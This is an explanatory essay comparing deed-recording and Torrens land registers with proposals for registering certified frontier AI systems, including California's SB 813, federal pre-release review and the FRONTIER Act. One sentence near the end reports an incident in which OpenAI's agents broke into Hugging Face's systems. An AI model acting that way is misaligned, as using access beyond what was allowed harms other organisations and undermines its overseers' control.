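# Should a register of certified frontier AI systems confer status or only record claims? The Torrens comparison

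## How land registers record a claim or settle it

A public register is an official list whose entries have legal consequences. Governments keep them for companies, ships, vehicles and land, and the consequences differ even among land registers. In most of the United States, an entry in the land records shows that someone filed a deed on a given day, and a court decides any dispute over whether the deed was valid. Under the Torrens system, which began in South Australia in 1858 and spread through Australia and New Zealand, the entry itself makes the registered person the owner, and the state compensates people who lose land as a result.

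Lawmakers who set up a register of certified AI systems would have to make a similar choice. Suppose an approved body finds that a system meets a safety standard, and the finding goes on a public register. The entry could settle whether the system meets the standard, so that no court may reopen the question. It could show only that a developer filed a certificate on a certain date. Or courts could accept the entry until somebody proves it wrong. If the register only records claims, rival developers who claim the same right or advantage may have to resolve the dispute in court after their systems are already in use.

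*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) presents a registry of AI models as a foundational tool for governments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register of data assets and of AI agents, meaning systems that take actions without a human approving each one, and cites the Torrens register as one precedent among several. The proposed register need hold only the identity and legal status of each object. A register of safety certificates would hold different information, so the Torrens comparison needs a separate argument in that case.

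### Recording deeds

A land register is an official record either of rights in land or of the deeds that change those rights, according to the definition adopted by Galloway, Cantatore and Parsons in *Mapping the Bounds for Integration of Blockchain Titles in a Torrens System*. American counties mostly keep records of deeds.

A deed is a signed document that transfers land. The buyer takes it to the county recorder, who collects a fee, numbers the deed, stamps it with the date and time, and enters it in the public record, according to LegalMatch's *Recording Real Estate Documents*. From then on, the law treats everyone as aware of the deed, whether or not they have checked the record. Lawyers call this constructive notice.

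The recorder does not investigate whether the seller owned the land or whether the signature is genuine. In Texas, according to the Texas Real Estate Research Center, a valid deed must be in writing, be signed by the seller, name the buyer, describe the land, and be delivered to and accepted by the buyer. Recording a deed that fails one of these requirements does not make it valid. A careful buyer therefore traces the deeds back through earlier owners and judges whether each one is valid, or pays someone else to do it.

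Where recording does most of its work is the double sale, in which an owner sells the same land to two people. The old common-law rule was that the first buyer in time won. State legislatures have altered it, and UTCLE, the University of Texas law school's programme of continuing education, sorts the results into three types of statute:

- Under a race statute, the first buyer to record wins, even if that buyer knew of an earlier sale.
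- Under a notice statute, a later buyer who did not know of the earlier sale wins, whoever records first and even if nobody records.
- Under a race-notice statute, the later buyer must have been unaware of the earlier sale and must also record first.

Delaware has a race statute and Texas has a notice statute. California has a race-notice statute, as Underwood Law Firm's *What are the rules for race-notice/recording in California?* explains. Under all three, a first buyer who records promptly is safe from a later buyer, because a recorded deed counts as notice to everyone.

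These priority rules rank rival claims to the same property, but they do not guarantee that the winner owns anything. If the seller never had title, the buyer who ranks first has bought nothing. USLegal's *Race Statute Law and Legal Definition* contrasts recording with Torrens on this point. Under a recording system, courts determine who owns the land, and the system provides a framework for deciding whom the law will protect once a dispute has arisen.

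Listing claims by date does not mean that the earlier claim prevails. UTCLE warns people who examine Texas titles not to presume that the order of filing determines the order of rights. An entry's effect can also change over time. A quitclaim deed transfers whatever interest the giver has, without promising that there is any. Under a Texas statute, once a quitclaim deed has been on record for four years, it no longer affects whether later buyers count as buying in good faith.

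### Title by registration

Robert Richard Torrens was a customs official in South Australia who won a seat in the colony's parliament in 1857. He blamed the old way of proving ownership for ruining honest buyers, and *Delenda Est Carthago!* (Croucher 2008) recounts several of his examples. In one, land in the colony had passed to buyers through the administrators of an insolvent estate in India. The buyers built houses, a chapel, a school and a bishop's palace. Somebody then questioned the title the Indian court had given, and the Supreme Court of South Australia held that the whole property belonged to the insolvent's heir. By Torrens's figures, the heir would recover land worth about £1,600, along with buildings on which innocent people had spent at least £12,000.

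Torrens thought the problem was that title was derivative. Each owner's right depended on every earlier transfer, so a defect decades old could invalidate a recent purchase. He put his remedy to the colony's House of Assembly in June 1857, and it became law the following year. Ownership now passes when the registrar enters the transfer, rather than when it is signed and handed over, and each new entry starts the title afresh.

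NSW Land Registry Services maintains the New South Wales land register, which has a single folio for each piece of land. It updates the folio after every transaction and describes it as a document that the state government guarantees. The folio shows the owner and the mortgages, leases and other rights that burden the land. A buyer can rely on it without studying earlier transactions.

An entry with that much force needs more checking than a date stamp does. The Australian Capital Territory's *Land Titles Act 1925* lets the registrar-general demand documents from owners and lenders, summon them to explain, and block dealings to prevent fraud. Lawyers who lodge a document must certify it, and the Act provides for identity checks and compliance audits. These safeguards reduce the number of bad entries but cannot prevent them all, and the character of a Torrens system depends on what happens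 to the bad entries that are still registered.

Under the central rule of Torrens registration, called indefeasibility, earlier defects cannot defeat a registered title unless a listed exception applies. A Torrens statute that the High Court of Australia quoted in a 1934 judgment makes the certificate of title conclusive evidence in court. The owner takes the land subject to the burdens noted on the folio and free of all others, "except in case of fraud".

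In *Frazer v Walker* (1967), the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from New Zealand, confined that exception to actual fraud by the registered owner or the owner's agent. An honest buyer therefore keeps the land even if someone else committed fraud along the way.

Most Torrens statutes also recognise some overriding interests, which bind the owner even though the register does not show them. Common examples are short tenancies and certain easements (rights to use a neighbour's land, such as a right of way). A registered owner also remains bound by personal obligations, such as a promise made to the person now suing. Mondaq's *You may be the registered owner on the property title* describes a case in which the High Court of Australia left a woman's name on the register but held that half of the land was held in trust for a family company. Judges have disagreed about whether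 people who receive land as a gift get the full protection of the register. Teh (1974), in *Breskvar v. Wall*, contrasts a Victorian decision that denied them that protection with a Canadian one that found no such limit in the words of the statute.

Registrars and courts can correct mistakes, within limits. In *Frazer v Walker* the Privy Council held that a court can cancel or amend an entry only where the statute itself allows a claim against the registered owner. Otherwise, people could use correction to reopen the old disputes. Colin Biggers & Paisley's *Unsuccessful attempt to restore an easement* describes how this limit applied in New South Wales when a buyer acquired land whose folio no longer showed an easement. The buyer's title was free of the easement, and the attempt to restore it failed.

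A rule this strict will sometimes take land from a blameless person, and the assurance fund exists for that reason. It is public money that compensates people who lose rights because the register is treated as correct. In the classic design the loser first pursues the wrongdoer and turns to the fund if the wrongdoer has died, gone bankrupt or disappeared. The Australian Capital Territory's Act provides compensation for a person deprived of land, allows some claims against the registrar-general as a nominal defendant, and limits the cases in which the Territory is liable. The fund replaces the value of the land, and the land itself stays with the registered owner. (Who would finance anything comparable for AI is a separate question.)

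Both the protection and the compensation depend on what the register contains. *Registration = Protection* (Kirsop, 2008) gives the example of a forged mortgage. If the registered document sets out the debt, the lender wins and the owner claims on the compensation fund. If the debt appears only in an unregistered side agreement, the owner wins and the lender probably cannot claim on the fund.

### When the registered document is a forgery

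Courts took most of a century to choose between two rules on how far indefeasibility goes when a forged document is registered. Under immediate indefeasibility, an honest person who registers a forged transfer becomes the secure owner at once. Under deferred indefeasibility, that person's title remains open to attack, and only the next honest buyer to register is safe.

The deferred view comes from *Gibbs v Messer*, an appeal from Victoria that the Privy Council decided in 1891. As Teh recounts the facts, Mrs Messer left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell, while she was overseas. Cresswell forged and registered a transfer to a "Hugh Cameron", who did not exist, then borrowed a large sum from the McIntyres on a mortgage in Cameron's name. The McIntyres registered their mortgage in good faith. The Victorian courts held that the mortgage bound Mrs Messer's land, though she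 could pay it off and recover her costs from the assurance fund. The registrar appealed, and the Privy Council gave Mrs Messer her land back free of the mortgage. The McIntyres bore the loss because they had dealt with a forger and not with the person on the register.

Lord Watson also said, more broadly, that someone who registers a forged deed gets no valid title but can pass one to a later buyer who pays and acts in good faith. Teh finds a gap in this logic, because a person with no title should have none to pass on.

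*Frazer v Walker* reached the opposite result. Mr and Mrs Frazer owned a farm in suburban Auckland. Mrs Frazer borrowed £3,000 on it from a couple named Radomski and forged her husband's signature on the mortgage. The Radomskis, who knew nothing of the forgery, registered the mortgage. When Mrs Frazer defaulted, they sold the farm at auction to Walker, who registered in turn. New Zealand's Court of Appeal found for Walker because he was a later buyer in good faith, which would also protect him under deferred indefeasibility. But the Privy Council held that the Radomskis' mortgage had been secure from the moment of registration. Lord Wilberforce wrote that while a person remains the registered owner, "no adverse claim (except as specifically admitted) may be brought against him".

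Australia's High Court took the same approach in *Breskvar v Wall* in December 1971. The Breskvars, who owned land in Queensland, had borrowed money and given the lender their certificate of title and a signed transfer with the buyer's name left blank. A Queensland statute made such a transfer void. The lender filled in the name of Wall, who was a party to the fraud, and had him registered as owner. Wall sold the land to a company that knew nothing of this. Before the company could register, the Breskvars found out and lodged a caveat, a notice on the register that holds up further dealings.

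The court held that registration had made Wall the owner although the transfer was void. Because of his fraud, the Breskvars could recover the title from him, but until they did, he had a title to sell. The decision closes the gap Teh had found in *Gibbs v Messer* by showing that a title can pass on registration and still be open to challenge.

After Wall was registered, the judges still had to rank two unregistered claims: the Breskvars' claim to recover the land and the company's claim to receive it. They preferred the company's, mainly because the Breskvars had handed over the documents that let Wall pose as owner. Hurrell, in *Breskvar and Another v. Wall and Others*, welcomed the decision as proof that registration now "spells certainty". That is true of the title Wall received, but only litigation settled the two unregistered claims.

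The choice between the two doctrines is largely about who should carry the risk of forgery. The deferred rule puts it on the person who deals with the forger and might have caught the deception. As Teh points out, buyers must then find out whether the person they are dealing with is the registered owner or has that owner's authority, which is much of the trouble Torrens set out to remove. The immediate rule spares buyers this work but puts the risk on an owner who may have done nothing at all, so it is hard to defend without a working assurance fund.

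### Two disputes under each system

The table covers two disputes over land that Ann owns. In the first, Ann sells the land to Ben and then to Carol, and only Carol registers. In the second, a forger transfers the land to Ben, who registers. Ben and Carol pay a fair price and act honestly throughout.

| Dispute and system | Who gets the land | Who bears the loss | What a court may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
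| Double sale, deeds recording | Carol | Ben, unless he recovers from Ann | Whether the deeds are valid; what Carol knew; whether Ann had title |
| Double sale, Torrens | Carol | Ben, unless he recovers from Ann | Whether Carol acted fraudulently or owes Ben a personal duty |
| Forgery, deeds recording | Ann | Ben, unless he recovers from the forger or an insurer | Whether the deed is a forgery |
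| Forgery, Torrens with immediate indefeasibility | Ben | The assurance fund, if Ann qualifies | Whether Ben took part in the fraud; what Ann is owed |
| Forgery, Torrens with deferred indefeasibility | Ann, while Ben is still on the register | Ben, unless he recovers from the forger | Whether the transfer is a forgery; whether a later buyer has registered |

The double sale ordinarily has the same outcome under both systems, so a recording system with a sensible priority rule handles it about as well as a Torrens register does. The outcomes can differ if Carol, the second buyer, knows about Ben. In a race state she still wins. In a notice or race-notice state she loses, and the trial is likely to focus on what she knew, or should have guessed from seeing Ben living on the land. Torrens statutes generally provide that knowing about an unregistered claim is not fraud in itself, so Carol usually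 keeps the land unless she did something dishonest or had promised to respect Ben's purchase. Ben could have protected himself by registering or lodging a caveat. Because he did neither, he may find it hard to persuade the assurance fund that the register caused his loss.

The two systems treat a forgery differently. In a recording state, a forged deed is void, so Ann keeps her land however promptly Ben filed. The three priority statutes do not apply, because Ann sold to nobody. If Ben sells to Carol, she gets nothing either, and any number of honest buyers can pay for the land before anyone discovers the forgery. Under Torrens, registration gives good title despite the forgery, either to Ben (immediate indefeasibility) or to Carol once she registers (deferred indefeasibility). Ann is then left with a claim for money.

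### From land to AI systems

On the AI side of the comparison, a frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models. Several laws and bills define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer is the business that builds the model. A deployer uses a system that another business developed, such as a bank that runs a purchased model in its customer service. Certification is a finding by an authority or an approved outside body that a system or its developer meets a stated standard.

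An entry recording such a certificate could have several legal effects. Blycha and colleagues observe that these effects come from the register together with the legal rules attached to it. Five are worth distinguishing, from the weakest claim about the truth of an entry to the strongest.

An entry can show only that a named developer filed a particular document on a particular date, without establishing that the document is accurate. A county's deed records work the same way for deeds.

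Registration can also be a condition of operating. Blycha and colleagues compare company, vehicle and ship registration, which ensures that somebody identifiable answers for harm, though it does not prevent every harm. They report that the European Union already requires providers of listed high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in a database before putting the systems on the market. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more technical identification register that would record who owns the companies through which AI agents act and hold cryptographic keys, so that the other party to a transaction could check an agent's credentials in milliseconds.

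An entry in a register can decide which of several competing claims takes priority. The plainest example in land law is the race statute, under which the first claimant to record prevails. Blycha and colleagues give the example of Australia's register of security interests in personal property, where registration determines which creditor has priority but doesn't give anyone title to the goods.

A rebuttable presumption, under which a court accepts a fact until the other side disproves it, is stronger than any of these. Scotland's Digital Assets Act 2026, as Blycha and colleagues summarise it, presumes that the person who controls a digital asset owns it. Under a similar rule for an AI register, a court would presume that a certified system met its standard unless a challenger proved otherwise.

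The strongest kind of entry is conclusive, which means a court must accept it as true. The certificate of title in *Frazer v Walker* had this force, subject to the exceptions in the statute. If an AI system's entry were conclusive, a person injured by the system could not argue that the certifying body had made an honest mistake.

Legislators can combine these effects. They could forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered system, rank competing applications by filing date, and still let a court find that any certificate on the register is wrong. Arguments about whether a register should "confer status" tend to treat these three questions as one, but legislators can answer each separately.

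A register of certified frontier AI systems raises three questions. The first is whether a system may be deployed, and here an entry works as a permit. The second is whether the certificate is correct, a question of fact about the system and the standard. The third is whose claim has priority when two developers want the same thing.

On a land register the last two are nearly the same. Only one person can own the whole of a plot outright, so finding that Carol owns it also means finding that Ben does not. Safety certificates are different because two rival models can both meet the standard or both fail it, and the date on which each developer filed does not affect either result. Filing order matters only where the law gives developers something that they cannot all have.

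## The case for registration that confers status

The case for a binding entry depends on how much work and doubt other people could avoid if nobody could reopen the certifier's finding.

Deployers would save the most work. Suppose a bank, a hospital group and a school district each want to buy the same model. All three need to know how safe it is but are poorly placed to find out. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, points out that developers keep the design of most AI systems secret and that outsiders who see only a system's outputs have trouble testing it. A certifier with access to the developer's records could assess the model once and put the result on the register. The three buyers could then rely on the entry as a buyer of Torrens land relies on the folio.

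An accurate list would spare them this testing even without legal force. Legal force matters if the model injures a patient and the certificate proves to be mistaken, because a court may then ask whether the hospital group should have looked further. The group's lawyers will foresee that question and order their own checks before the purchase, so the testing will be duplicated after all. If the court had to accept the entry, the group would have no legal reason to repeat the checks.

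A binding entry does not make the patient safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If an entry rests on a bad test, it still protects the hospital group in court, but the fault remains in the model.

If registration settled that a developer's testing was adequate, the developer would know this on the day of launch. Under California's general rule of negligence, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and a court decides what ordinary care required after the injury has happened. The developer of a new kind of system has few past verdicts to go by.

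That security also gives developers a reason to apply. Certification costs money, opens a company's records to outsiders and may end in refusal. A voluntary scheme has to offer something in return, and developers value legal protection more than a badge.

Courts would also have less to decide. Millions of people may use one model, so many juries could have to decide whether its developer tested it properly. Winning the first case gives the developer limited protection, because the verdict does not bind later plaintiffs who were not parties to it. A conclusive entry would settle the question once, but it would also bind injured people who had no part in the certifier's decision.

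A register entry that creates only a rebuttable presumption might not save the courts anything. According to fiscal notes in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), such a presumption could attract extra claims and make trials more complex, at a staff cost of about $10,500 for each court day.

### California's original liability shield

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given certificates much of this force. The state attorney general would designate private certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Each applicant for designation would write its own plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan would also specify how long a certificate lasted and which updates required a new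 one. The attorney general could not modify the plan, and a designation would expire after three years.

In return, the bill offered a liability shield. Certification would be an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, so a claim would fail if the defendant proved that the model was certified when the injury happened. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The committee read the defence as covering developers, deployers and end users, even if they had been negligent.

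The defence would have worked much like immediate indefeasibility. A court would have asked whether the certificate existed, and an honest mistake by the certifier would not have mattered, just as the forged signature in *Frazer v Walker* did not matter once the lenders had registered their mortgage. The exception for intentional misconduct resembles the Torrens exception for the owner's own fraud. Torrens systems compensate people who lose land through the register, but SB 813 included no fund for people injured by a wrongly certified model.

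Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit that sponsored the bill, presented legal protection as one side of a trade. Its co-founder, Andrew Freedman, argued that companies would volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety and in return would get protection from certain levels of legal risk, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. Freedman accepted that some risk would remain but said the trade "creates a system of less risk than the industry standard". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who became a policy fellow at Fathom, helped come up with the idea.

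Fathom also told the Senate that expert private bodies, unlike fixed regulation, could adjust their oversight as the technology changed. It cited private accounting standards, federal cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED certificate for green buildings. These examples show that people can trust a standard that no legislature wrote. The case for barring lawsuits also depends on Freedman's claim that certified companies will cause less harm. If the reduction is large enough, the public may benefit overall even though some injured people lose their legal claims. Nobody could test Freedman's claim in 2025, because no certifier was yet working under such a law.

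The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the trade would make AI more dangerous. The risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to take care, and a successful lawsuit compensates the victim. With immunity, they argued, a certified developer would have "little economic reason to continuously assess emerging risks". In their example, a company buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages from either the company or the developer. A deployer might prefer not to look for problems, since knowing about them could help prove intent.

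Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defence was unnecessary. If a certifier sets a good standard, a company can already tell the court that it complied, and the court can give that weight. On this view, the defence changes the result only when the standard is inadequate. That goes a little too far, because a company that complied with a good standard still has to pay for a trial and may lose it. A developer would seek certification largely to avoid that cost and uncertainty.

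The self-driving car example counts against broad legal protection more than against binding entries in general. A narrower law could make an entry conclusive proof only that the application met a stated standard on the day of the test. A court could then still hold the company responsible for ignoring what it saw afterwards. But that law would protect developers and deployers less, so they would have less reason to seek a certificate.

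McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Deployers and users lost their protection altogether. The committee approved the bill on 29 April 2025 by ten votes to none.

### What California enacted

The bill stalled in 2025, and Freedman told Axios that the next version would change the type of legal protection it offered. By 5 January 2026 McNerney had removed the presumption too. The certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), could still certify models.

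The Senate Rules Committee's analysis gives no reason for the removal. Opposition is a plausible reason, since the California Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Attorneys of California had both opposed the bill in 2025 and still opposed it in January. TechNet, a technology trade group, now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Although TechNet opposed the bill, its complaint supports Fathom's original point that companies need a reason to volunteer.

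Later amendments removed the certificates as well. By June 2026 the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, a minimum for legal compliance and a more demanding one for IVOs to apply. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry. The Assembly committee suggested working groups, or closer integration into an existing agency. The final text replaces the commission with the state's Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups.

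The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 no longer contained a liability shield. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone has audited an AI system to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from that system. This comes close to expressly rejecting a conclusive register entry. The provision also refers only to the fact that an audit took place and does not require that the system passed.

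The act does not require anyone to hire an IVO before developing or deploying a system. Failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability, and the agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not a state endorsement of any system.

The state designates the auditor (the IVO). By 1 January 2028 the agency must set out how to apply. An applicant will have to show its qualifications and disclose the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency will consider the applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of misleading statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its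 funding. It may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full information for five years.

The subject of the audits changed too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive versions, shows that audits under an earlier definition assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the enacted definition, they assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find these controls adequate without finding that the model is safe.

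Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). California will therefore have a register that confers legal status on auditors, but an audit will give the audited model no legal status.

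Fathom has promoted the IVO model in other states, so far with similarly modest results. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia's governor had signed a law directing a legislative commission to evaluate a framework for IVOs. It also reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. A bill in Ohio would create a presumption in favour of developers.

### Government review before release

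The federal government has its own process for examining models before the public can use them. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One provision told officials to develop a voluntary framework for access to "covered frontier models". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

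According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but refused to disclose its contents. It had still not published the document on 10 September, the date of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

People briefed on the framework have described parts of it to reporters. It covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning their developers do not release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers may hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Officials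 from several agencies would examine it in a high-security environment.

Nothing made public gives a successful review any legal effect, such as a defence in court for the developer. Section 3(c) of the order, quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, so a developer may release its model without the review.

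A review can still affect the market. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Its secrecy also defeats two of the main arguments for a binding entry. A deployer cannot sensibly rely on a test whose standard it has never seen, and a developer outside the meetings cannot know in advance what the reviewers expect. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework.

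### A licence to release a model

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, would make approval compulsory. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He takes the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as the example to follow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection has quoted the essay at length.

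Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If a model failed to meet high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

Under this proposal, developers would know before launch whether they may release a model. Seeking approval would be mandatory, so the scheme would not need a liability shield to attract applicants. The government could still reverse a release if later evidence showed that the model was dangerous. The proposal also leaves open how approval would affect lawsuits. Approval of a medical device, for comparison, blocks some claims by injured patients but not others.

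Other proposals require outside scrutiny without requiring approval. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to retain an IVO to check their compliance twice a year. As in California, the IVO would hold the licence, which a federal centre would issue. The centre could also refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement.

To compare these schemes with a conclusive entry, suppose a certifier or reviewer makes an honest mistake and passes an unsafe model. The model injures someone the next day, and that person sues.

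| Scheme | Effect of the pass in court | What the court may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive entry that the model met its standard | The court must accept that it did | Whether the defendant was careless in a way the standard does not cover |
| SB 813, March 2025 | The claim fails | Whether the misconduct was intentional; whether the certificate was in force |
| SB 813, as amended in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care | Whether the evidence shows otherwise; whether a deployer was careless |
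| SB 813, as enacted | The fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence | Every issue in the case |
| Federal review before release | None that the government has published | Every issue in the case |
| Amodei's proposal | None specified | Every issue, unless the eventual statute limits the claim |

The first version of SB 813 went further than a conclusive entry in one respect, because it defeated a claim even if the developer had been careless about something the certifier never examined. It was weaker in other respects. It applied only to injury and property claims, the certifier could withdraw the certificate, and the attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation if a certified model caused significant harm. Opponents led by the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy noted that the shield would stay in place during these steps. A developer would therefore have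 had strong protection against claims by people already injured but little assurance about the future.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Where private certifiers compete for customers, developers have a reason to choose the most lenient one, and certifiers have a reason to lower their standards. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of such a "race to the bottom" under SB 813. Making certificates binding worsens the problem, because a developer gains more from a certificate that defeats lawsuits than from one that a court can disregard.

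A Torrens system avoids this problem by giving buyers no choice of registrar. The registrar works for the state and applies one statute to everybody. Under the first version of SB 813, by contrast, each certifier would have written its own plan, so a developer could have shopped for an easier standard as well as an easier inspector. The problem comes from letting developers choose among certifiers that set their own standards, and a legislature could give entries binding effect without allowing that.

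A common standard written by a public body would remove much of the choice. Rules about payment would also help. The enacted SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate but forbids any fee that depends on the result, which stops a developer from paying only for a pass. The developer can still switch to another IVO the next year, so an IVO with few clients has a reason to please it.

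An assessor may also depend on a developer for more than fees, because it may need the developer's models and computing power to do its work at all. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

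If entries are to bind courts, it is safer for a regulator to assign each developer a certifier and to pay certifiers from a common pool. Anthropic's policy framework, as the Assembly committee describes it, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Assignment only works if there are enough competent certifiers. In 2025 Fathom told the Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise, and counted itself among them.

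## The case for a register that only records

A register that only records claims does not need certifiers, so a government could open one before a competent certifying industry exists. The registrar would only date and store what developers filed.

Governments cannot be sure who is building the most capable AI models, and nobody yet has a dependable way to test whether such a model is safe. Compulsory filing could identify the developers fairly quickly, but it would not improve the tests. Certifying a model as safe on the basis of weak tests could do more harm than only recording its developer's claims.

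### Finding out who builds what

In 2023 policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about generative AI, and the companies could only guess what their competitors were building. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed compulsory registration as the remedy. It would apply to models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

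A developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The model and the data would stay with the developer. Only the government would see the filing, and officials would have to keep trade secrets confidential. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would at least lose its registration.

That penalty matters because the proposal would also bar developers from deploying an unregistered model and customers from using its services. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares commercial buyers to employers, who are penalized if they don't check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Buyers would do much of the monitoring, which would spare the government the cost of searching for unregistered models. A foreign developer beyond the reach of the country's courts would still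 have to register to sell there.

McKernon and colleagues worked out the filing in more detail in 2024. Developers would report each qualifying model before public release. They would state how much computing power they had used, where the training data came from, how they protected the model from theft and monitored it after release, and how it had performed in any safety tests. Twice a year they would confirm or update the entry. To limit the work, a developer could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones.

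The 2024 design rules out licensing requirements and mandatory standards. An entry would therefore record that a developer had reported certain test results, and no official would have to repeat the tests. Hadfield's 2026 version keeps this feature. Developers would disclose which tests they had conducted, but the law would not require particular tests or minimum scores.

Hadfield places the registry in a long line of records that made people and property visible to the state. Two of the examples concern land. Officials mapped plots to collect tax, and modern property registration lets owners borrow against their land. A tax collector needs a name for each plot and can correct a wrong name the following year, but a bank that lends against the plot needs to know that the borrower owns it. The proposed registry is closer to the tax map.

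Officials could use such a map to compare developers. If one developer reported a dangerous capability, they could ask whether competitors had looked for it in their own models. No single company can make that comparison, because each sees only its own work. Hadfield also expects the registry's staff to build the technical knowledge that any later regulator would need.

All of this depends on honest filings, and a registry that runs no tests will have trouble catching a developer that lies. It might find out from a whistleblower or an accident. Some of the precedents McKernon and colleagues cite are stricter. Laboratories in the United States that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register and describe their security measures, and government inspectors verify their filings. That precedent supports having a register, but it also suggests that somebody should check the entries.

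### Filing as a condition of operating

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July 2026, would make a much thinner filing a legal duty. Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The duty would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large frontier developer, whichever came later. To qualify, a company must have trained or started training a frontier model. Over the previous three years, the company and its affiliates must also have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

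The disclosure statement gives the developer's names, its principal place of business, its offices in the United States and three contacts. Most of the rest concerns ownership. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or owned that much during the previous five years. A publicly traded developer only has to name an owner of 50% or more.

Developers would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if any of the information changed materially or a frontier model changed owners. An under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post, would publish a list of the developers that had filed, without their contact details.

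A developer that operated without a current statement, filed false information or failed to pay the fee would owe $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. Over a year that is $3.65 million, about 1% of the average annual AI spending that brings a company under the clause. The fine alone would not deter a large developer. But the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce section 4, and a company that still refused to file might have to stop work on its models.

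Developers must therefore file a statement to operate, but nobody examines a model before accepting the statement. Nothing in the clause lets the under secretary refuse a complete filing because a model is dangerous. Other parts of the bill require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework, but a bad audit would not take a developer off the list. The very largest developers must also retain a licensed IVO.

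The bill also requires most of the information that Hadfield wants, but through other channels. A developer must publish a report on its own website by the day it deploys a new frontier model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If the developer redacts anything, it must send the full version to the under secretary. Large developers must also submit, normally every three months, a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

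Covering internal work improves on the earlier proposals, which required registration only when a developer was about to release a model. Unreleased models can also cause harm. Toner, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), warned that people inside a company could misuse such models or that the models could leak to adversaries.

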